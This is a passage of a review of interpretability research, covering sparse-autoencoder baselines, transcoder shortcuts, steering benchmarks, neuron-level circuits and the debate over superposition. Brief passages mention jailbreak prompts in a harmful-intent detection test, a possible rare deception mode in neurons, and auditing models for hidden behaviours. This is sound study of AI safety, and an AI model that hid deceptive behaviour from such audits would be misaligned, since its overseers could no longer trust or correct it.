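| Label accuracy | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row is for JumpReLU SAEs and the others are for BatchTopK SAEs. The detection result is the most worrying, because a dictionary with entirely random decoder directions did as well as a trained one. With 73,728 features, almost any concept will match some of them by chance.

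The soft-frozen results are less damaging to SAEs than they look. A cosine similarity of 0.8 still lets 36% of a direction's squared length come from training. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training had plenty of room to change these directions. The completely frozen dictionaries were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a rejection of SAEs, and suggest that any new design should beat these baselines by a wide margin.

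### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

A dictionary could pass all of these checks and still produce a misleading graph. A CLT feature can write to every later layer, so it can skip intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training rewards such shortcuts.

The toy example is a two-layer model that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is either 1 or −1, and XOR is true when the two inputs differ. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they knew the correct mechanism. The first layer has four neurons:

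$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both are 0. The sum $e + f$ is therefore 1 only when $a$ and $b$ differ, and $g + h$ does the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

This is 1 only when both pairs differ. The model needs two steps, because the second layer uses what the first has computed.

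The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the model's outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoders reproduced the two steps. The CLT had no active features in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four combinations of inputs that make the answer true and wrote the answer directly. A graph of this CLT would show the inputs leading straight to the answer. But the original model cannot compute the answer if the connection between its two layers is cut.

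The sparsity penalty helps to explain why the CLT took the shortcut. With TopK, only the number of active features matters, so an active feature can write to more layers at no extra cost. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty for JumpReLU depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors, joined end to end as one long vector. If a feature writes a vector of length $r$ to each of $N$ layers, the joined length is

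$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2 + \cdots + r^2} = r\sqrt{N}$$

Using a separate feature for each layer would give a total penalty of $rN$. For 16 layers, the penalty is $4r$ for the single feature and $16r$ for the separate ones. The tanh term reduces the shortcut's relative penalty even further for strong features.

Experiments on real models fit this explanation but don't prove it. In GPT-2, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for 60 prompts in Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the model's top answer came from the first two layers when the researchers used a CLT, but were spread fairly evenly across layers when they used per-layer transcoders.

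CLT graphs and per-layer graphs can lead to different conclusions about the same answer. Gemma 2 2B completes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence with "sell". The CLT graph suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. The per-layer graph also included a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs. This feature was active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing it changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to this feature in the CLT.

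This is good evidence that the CLT missed something the model uses, but it is only one case. One commenter objected that it shows a missing feature rather than a general bias. Another had trained CLTs for Qwen3 with a proposed fix, which penalises each layer's decoder separately, and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers, so the shape of the penalty may not be the whole explanation. The researchers acknowledge that lookup tables may be impractical in larger models, where there are far too many possible inputs to list.

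The best evidence for CLTs comes from interventions on the original model. The Dallas graph came from a CLT and still included Texas as an intermediate step, and the swap to California confirmed that step. Lindsey and colleagues also report that other groups have reproduced many of the original findings. Replications that also use CLTs are weaker evidence, because a shared bias could cause the same mistake in each.

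Per-layer transcoders can also depart from the model's mechanism, as an update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows using a model that calculates absolute values as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. When the two kinds of graph disagree, the most direct test is to block the connection between the layers in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the model is only carrying a concept forward, and break if the model needs the intermediate step.

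### Comparison with simpler methods

Smith and colleagues asked whether SAEs were better than simpler tools at a practical task, detecting harmful intent. They chose this task because they expected SAEs to have an advantage. A classifier based on a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 of different kinds. Some of the harmful test prompts used jailbreaks (phrasings designed to get around a model's refusals) that had not appeared in training. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocuous, such as synonyms for its key words. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on all of them.

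The SAEs did worse. No single feature could properly separate even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, but it was noticeably less accurate on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team had expected the opposite, and this result, together with similar ones elsewhere, led them to give SAE research a lower priority.

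The team did find SAEs useful for checking the data. One of the features that best separated the two groups of prompts responded to question marks, which showed that only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers corrected this before training the probes, so the SAE may have helped the probes that outperformed it. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports similar results from simpler methods for finding this kind of accidental pattern. Smith and colleagues also caution that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might do poorly on this task.

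*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on many more concepts, taking 500 from Neuronpedia's labels for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. It tested how well methods detect a concept in text and how well they steer the model, which means changing its activations, weights or prompt so that its answers include the concept. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

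| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
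| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The SAEs did poorly at both detection and steering when Wu and colleagues chose features by their labels. Choosing features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering, so a feature that detects a concept well may not be good at producing it. Even then, the detection score was barely higher than the 0.914 of a classifier that counts words. Detection and steering results also differed for linear probes, which were among the best at detection but steered worse than SAEs. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the SAEs' weakness to the labels, because Neuronpedia's labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

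In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better labels would help. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their own posts by topic. For each tag, they looked for a feature that was active on many tokens in posts with that tag and on few in other posts. They kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters and tuned the steering strength for each.

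With labels from several of the forums, the SAE features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as the LoRA baseline in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Features with randomly chosen Neuronpedia labels scored about as poorly as Wu and colleagues had found. The improvement therefore probably came partly from choosing and labelling the features better. Prompting improved too, so the concepts were probably also easier to work with.

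This is only a partial answer to AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen started with features that matched a tag well, while AxBench used a broad sample of concepts from the published labels. Their results show that some features give good control, but they don't show that a user who wants to control a particular concept will find a feature for it. The method also needs tagged text, which removes some of the advantage of learning features without labels. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a way of damaging the model in a controlled way and see it as more useful for research than for products. In research, steering can confirm that a feature has the effect its label suggests.

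### Tests with known answers

Synthetic data lets researchers count how many of the true features a dictionary has found, which is impossible with a real model. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Concepts that rarely appear in text may therefore be the hardest to find, even if they are important.

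Features in this test were active independently of one another, which is unrealistic. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes more realistic data that SAELens can generate, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies in which a narrow feature can be active only when its parent is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing dictionaries with only 4,096 features, because a dictionary for a real model probably also has fewer features than the model itself. Training a dictionary of this size takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 processor.

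Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, despite reconstructing the data poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose features one at a time, subtracting each feature's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed the data well by exploiting interference between overlapping features, but didn't learn the true features. Both results are further reasons not to choose a dictionary by its reconstruction error.

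These patterns resemble results from SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs on real language models. SAEBench measures abilities such as detecting concepts and separating related ones, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that its scores vary too much between training runs to reveal small improvements. A synthetic benchmark can reveal them and show why a design fails. Because its data is built from sparse directions, which is the assumption behind SAEs, failure on it is a serious warning, but a design that succeeds may still not work on a language model.

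### Which failures the standard scores reveal

Most published dictionaries come with some combination of explained variance, rise in loss, number of active features and label accuracy. These measurements reveal only some possible failures.

| Failure | Visible in standard scores? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Large reconstruction error | Yes | Look at the rise in loss, not just the share recovered |
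| Missing information about one concept | No | Compare probes on the original and reconstructed activations, using unfamiliar examples |
| Features that depend on the random seed | No | Match the features against a second training run |
| Absorption | No; sparsity may improve | Look for labelled examples on which the general feature is inactive |
| Features that reflect the text rather than anything learned | Often not | Train the same dictionary on a model with random weights |
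| Skipped steps in a graph | No; reconstruction may be perfect | Block the connection between layers in the original model |
| Features that detect a concept but don't control it | No | Change the feature and compare the effect with prompting and other simple methods |

The last two failures appear only under intervention, and testing for them requires no new dictionary. The checks for seed dependence and random weights usually require one, although Gemma Scope 2 already includes some of the copies needed to check seed dependence. For a graph of a multi-step answer, the steps to test first are those that appear in either the per-layer graph or the cross-layer graph but not both.

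## Tracing circuits through the model's own neurons

Reconstruction errors, absorption and features that depend on the random seed all come from the learned dictionary. Tracing influence through the model's own neurons would avoid these problems and require no dictionary training. Most of the field had ruled this out because neurons seemed too polysemantic to interpret. Since late 2025, several groups have challenged that assumption, and some now argue that researchers misread the evidence for superposition from the start.

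### Where to measure a neuron

Most current models use gated neurons. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write what one such neuron adds to the residual stream as

$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(w_{in}\cdot x)\,w_{out}$$

Here $x$ is the vector entering the feed-forward network. The neuron computes two scores from $x$, passes the first through Swish (a smooth relative of ReLU), and multiplies the result by the second. The product is the neuron's activation, a single number that can be positive or negative. The output projection multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's fixed vector, $w_{out}$, and adds up the resulting vectors.

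Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs usually measured activations after this projection, when each coordinate already mixes many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured them before it. On the same task and with the same scoring method, the circuits were about 100 times smaller than those found after the projection. Their likely explanation is that neurons, unlike the output coordinates, have distinct roles in the computation. Measuring after the projection was apparently part of the reason neurons did worse than SAEs in the earlier comparisons.

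### Scoring every neuron in one backward pass

To find a circuit, a researcher first picks a number to explain, such as how much higher the model scores "are" than "is" after "The parents". Switching off neurons one at a time would directly measure each one's effect on that number, but this is impractical for Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. The usual shortcut, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several points between two inputs. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes for it, and the method is known to be noisy on deep models.

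They replaced it with RelP, which needs one backward pass. The model runs normally, but the backward pass treats its nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers. Attention weights and normalisation divisors stay constant, as in an attribution graph. Swish multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1, and RelP freezes that number too. The remaining nonlinearity is the product inside each gated neuron. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 2, multiplying each factor by its gradient credits each with 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient here, so each factor gets 3 and the credit adds up correctly from layer to layer.

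The score of a neuron $v$ is then

$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $m$ is the number to explain, $x$ is the prompt and $x'$ is a contrasting prompt, here "The parent". Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.0 on the plural and 1.0 on the singular, and the gradient is 0.4. Its score is 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8, meaning that it moves the preference towards "are" by about 0.8. When no contrasting prompt is available, the method uses zero in place of $v(x')$. The circuit consists of the neurons with the highest scores.

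These circuits have no error nodes, because the neurons reproduce the feed-forward layer exactly. The approximation is instead in the gradient, which holds the multipliers fixed even though a large change in a neuron would change them too. Arora and colleagues therefore evaluate every circuit on the original model.

### Two hundred neurons for agreement

The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", the model must assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". The test used four sentence patterns, each with 300 sentence pairs for finding the circuit and 40 others for testing it.

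To test a circuit, the researchers set some neurons to their average activation over a dataset, which removes whatever they contributed on the particular sentence. They then calculate two measures:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

The preference for the correct verb is $m(M)$ in the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ when every neuron's activation is replaced by its average. It is $m(C)$ when only the neurons in the circuit keep their real activations, and $m(\overline{C})$ when only the neurons outside it do. For example, if $m(M) = 5.0$, $m(\varnothing) = 1.0$, $m(C) = 4.8$ and $m(\overline{C}) = 1.2$, faithfulness would be $(4.8 - 1.0)/(5.0 - 1.0) = 0.95$ and completeness would be $(1.2 - 1.0)/(5.0 - 1.0) = 0.05$.

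A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Low completeness is good here because it means little of the behaviour survives without the circuit. Attribution graphs have a different completeness score, for which higher is better.

About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures. With Integrated Gradients, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features, but RelP eliminated this difference. The SAEs had eight times as many features as the model's residual stream has dimensions, and their circuits could include error terms as nodes. On this task, training SAEs did not make circuits smaller. Tests on two Gemma 2 models also supported this conclusion.

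The comparison was with SAEs, though, and researchers who trace circuits mostly prefer transcoders. Arora and colleagues reply that nobody knows how much transcoders help either. Ameisen and colleagues never reported the simplest control, running their tracing algorithm with neurons instead of cross-layer features. They compared their graphs only with neurons chosen for their strong activations.

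Agreement is also one of the simplest behaviours. A list of neurons doesn't explain how they interact, and starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed around 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. A graph of that size is too large to read without more pruning or grouping.

### The Dallas circuit again

The question about the capital of the state containing Dallas is a better test of whether neurons can explain a model's behavior. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 such questions for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They traced the model's five most likely next tokens and kept each neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of those tokens' combined score. They interpreted the neurons using existing descriptions written by a language model.

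Tracing the Dallas question produced 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of another state. Changing any other group except "state" also altered the top answer, in ways that fitted the labels.

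The researchers picked the 23 readable neurons by hand from 257, which could make the results look better than they are. They also chose the strength of each intervention, between −4 and 4 times the original activation. These choices are less likely to explain a result that covers all 50 questions. The description of one neuron in the "say a capital" group refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Adjusting this neuron alone made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the questions.

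The replication also bears on the worry that cross-layer transcoders skip steps. A neuron writes only to the output of its own layer, so a neuron circuit can't take the shortcut that a cross-layer feature can, yet the replication still found the Texas step. It used a different model, so it doesn't directly confirm the graph of Haiku, but it makes it less likely that the Texas step in that graph is an artefact of the dictionary.

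Interpreting circuits still takes a lot of human labour. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group and describe neurons automatically.

### The challenge to superposition

Neuron circuits could work well even if many neurons mixed unrelated concepts. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had earlier studied neurons at OpenAI, made the stronger claim that most neurons do not. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, begins with the evidence that had persuaded much of the field, including him, that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily.

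That evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. One famous neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In 2019, he and Chris Olah also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it.

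The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He now rates 99–100% of the neurons in that layer as easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which split into separate neurons for particular kinds in the larger versions. This doesn't fit the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they run out of neurons, because the small versions should then have done so the most.

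This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for one image model's messy neurons. It is weaker evidence about language models, and it doesn't overturn the earlier experiments with toy models. Whether a model uses superposition also depends on more than whether its neurons are polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already listed three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Features may be perpendicular but not lined up with the neurons, the network may represent them nonlinearly, or it may combine simpler properties without having separate features.

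Linsefors (2026) takes an intermediate view in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. She also cites a Goodfire method for breaking a model's weights into components, which yielded fewer active components in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons. If she is right, a researcher might read computation from neurons and still want an SAE for the residual stream.

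### An audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata did a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron as two poles, one for positive and one for negative activations. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, the 2023 GPT-2 study, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, found under 2% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

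Much of the difference comes from how he interprets responses that seem unrelated. He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding during training to new patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think these responses were an arbitrary mixture.

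Cammarata describes the audit as a rough estimate. The share of neurons with a single function depends on how weak an activation he includes and on what he counts as one function. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations, but he describes these sets as relatively small samples. He included a cleanliness score because early reviewers wanted a number, but he warns against treating any single score as precise.

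### The companion study

In November, Tigges, Kowal and three colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, tested the case more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and asked whether its neurons are sparse, whether each has only a few functions, and whether a short description is enough to predict when it fires.

Making the experts' neuron activations sparse by removing the weakest 92.2% on every forward pass raised the prediction loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.0, this increase would mean the model typically gave the correct next token about 6% less probability.

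To count a neuron's functions, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later components used its output, then grouped the resulting small circuits into modes. Two passages on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes.

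AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A separate judge model used each description in three tests:

- The judge predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- It estimated the neuron's activation token by token. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions, and putting back the estimated activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This test covered only strong activations.
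- It wrote text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The second test is the most informative of the three because it measures the effect on the model rather than just agreement between a label and some text. Heap and colleagues had shown that labels can score well even for features of a model with random weights.

The 95% figure comes from a test against random text, which is easy for a judge because a label such as "Colorado" only has to separate passages about Colorado from passages about anything else. Separating them from passages about Utah would be harder. Even a judge with 95% accuracy can raise mostly false alarms if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. The judge would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly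 flag 495, so only 16% of its flags would be correct. The description would then work poorly as a monitor, though it might still be a good explanation.

### What counts as one job

Whether a neuron seems to have a single function depends on whether researchers look at what activates it or at its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on prompts about the name of a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and on prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John". Its published description, written from the texts that activate it, doesn't mention the name.

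Shone and Dunlap, working under Anthropic's Fellows programme, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is more precise than Cammarata's 90% but narrower, because it doesn't rule out a neuron adding one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

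Cammarata describes a similar case. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to do unrelated things until he noticed that it often detected that "boat" would come next. His tool had looked only at the preceding text. The correction is reasonable, but it shows how flexible the judgement can be. Someone who believes that neurons are clean can keep looking for a common thread, and there is no agreed point at which to give up. It would help to run a blind test, where people judge whether a set of passages has a common thread without knowing whether it came from a real neuron or a random direction.

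Gated neurons also complicate counting by poles. Each neuron has two scores, and its activation is positive when both are positive or both are negative. Counting by poles groups these two cases together. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector promotes the word "again". When both scores were negative, it fired where "again" was a likely next word, but they found no obvious pattern when both were positive. They also found no obvious pattern for one of the two combinations that give a negative activation.

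The two-negative case explained the OLMo neuron, even though it looks weak because Swish turns a negative score into a number close to zero. Tigges and colleagues also discuss restoring a model's reasoning by bringing back "double-negative" activations after removing the weak ones, which suggests that some small activations matter more than their size implies. A method that examines only the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range can miss a function that the neuron performs through small activations.

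### The share falls but the number rises

The most detailed criticism so far concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether Goodfire's result would hold across model sizes and families. The study covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on every token.

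Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
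| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For someone trying to explain an answer, the number of neurons or features involved matters more than their share of the total. ByteDance's cross-layer transcoder describes each token in Qwen3-8B with 360 features, though it leaves 27% of the variance unexplained. A dictionary's description is much shorter than the neurons' but less accurate. The 200-neuron agreement circuit is consistent with the table because it accounts for a single choice between two verb forms, while the table covers everything the model predicts.

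The Goodfire figure also looks less extreme under different counting rules. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, but they also kept all of a shared expert that processes every token. Counting the shared expert raises the proportion kept to about 18%. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same loss limit. Both shares are still well below what the dense Gemma models need.

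Mixture-of-experts models may also make their neurons look more selective than they are. A router decides which expert processes each token, so a neuron receives only the tokens sent to its expert, and its strongest activations fall on a narrow range of them. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The check has not yet covered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the result may not apply there because the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. A planned test of Cammarata's 90% estimate had not appeared by the end of November 2026.

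### The reception

Some prominent researchers rejected Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Arora and colleagues thank Potts for comments on their paper, which suggests he isn't opposed to studying neurons. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the essay's claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

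Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% conflict less than they seem to, because knowing the main function of most neurons doesn't explain how a few hundred thousand of them combine to produce the next word, or why attention moved information from one token to another.

Another objection concerns the text researchers use to test neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the Goodfire work but notes that interpretability is largely meant to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. An average over ordinary text gives little weight to such situations. Unlike the rare tornado mode of a Colorado neuron, a rare mode connected with deception would be harmful, yet it would barely affect any of the scores above.

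Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells interpretability. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to want outside replication, but it doesn't justify dismissing the results. The essay also argues against dictionaries like the ones Goodfire released in 2025, and Arora and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce and Stanford, had already reached a more limited version of the same conclusion. The Anthropic Fellows' results are slightly less independent, because Anthropic backs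 Goodfire.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then used them for safety tasks in open-weight models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also fallen short of trained classifiers. The neurons matched trained methods at steering, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. Because they need no extra training, it makes sense to try them before building or downloading a dictionary.

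### Models built to be legible

Developers can train a new model to have readable parts instead of looking for them in an existing one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. They trained these models on Python code and pruned them to the smallest part that could still do a simple task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar prediction loss, and often simple enough to follow by hand. But sparser weights made a model of a given size less capable, and matching an ordinary model took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Larger models improved the trade-off, but the team struggled to keep circuits interpretable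 beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The extra computation makes it unlikely that anyone will build a frontier model this way. The team's early attempts to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one may be more useful, because researchers would then need the sparse model only to explain the ordinary model's behaviour on a narrow task.

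## Having language models label features and run the experiments

A researcher can take one to two hours to annotate a single attribution graph. Automated interpretability uses language models to do this work, label features and, more recently, choose and run experiments. Labels are already cheap enough to produce for every feature in a large suite, but it is harder to find out which ones are wrong.

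### Writing and scoring a label

Most labels come from a three-step process. A program runs the model over a large body of text and saves the passages where a feature is most active. A second language model, the explainer, reads some of these passages with the active tokens marked and writes a short description of the feature. A scorer, usually another language model, then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in passages the explainer has not seen.

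OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the 2023 study of GPT-2's neurons, used a scoring method called simulation. The scorer predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions, $s_i$, and the real activations, $a_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

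A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and a score near 0 means the two are unrelated. OpenAI's explanations averaged 0.151, as Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. Scores fell sharply as the model being explained got larger, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*.

Simulation is slow because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. In July 2024 EleutherAI tested two faster methods. In detection, the scorer reads a few whole passages and picks out the ones that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the feature. If a feature responds to "stop" in "don't stop the music", the scorer should accept a mark on "stop" and reject one on "music". Fuzzing can therefore catch a label that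 identifies the right passages but the wrong tokens within them.

The average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated with simulation scores at 0.61. Fuzzing worked less well than EleutherAI had hoped, because the scorer was very poor at rejecting wrongly marked passages, even though the wrongly marked tokens were random. The later paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, presents five scoring techniques.

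Labels written from only the passages that activate a feature most strongly tended to be too narrow, and EleutherAI got better ones by sampling passages from the feature's full range of activations. Asking the explainer to reason step by step didn't help. A low score can mean either that the label is bad or that the feature has no simple meaning. To separate the two, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* measures interpretability without writing a label first.

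### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label can fail in two ways, which precision and recall measure separately:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active passages that fit the label}}{\text{all passages that fit the label}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{active passages that fit the label}}{\text{all active passages}}$$

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a million passages contain the word "stop". It follows "don't" in 60, "won't" in 40 and something else in 900, so the feature is active on 100 passages.

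The label "the word stop" is too broad. It fits all 100 active passages, so its recall is 100%, but it also fits 900 others, so its precision is 10%. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow. It fits only active passages, so its precision is 100%, but it doesn't fit the 40 with "won't", so its recall is 60%.

Many automatic scores would rank these two labels in the wrong order. A detection test often compares active passages with random ones, and a random passage hardly ever contains "stop". With 20 random passages, there is a 98% chance that none reveals the broad label's flaw. The last two columns of the table show the average of the share of active passages that match the label and the share of inactive passages that don't.

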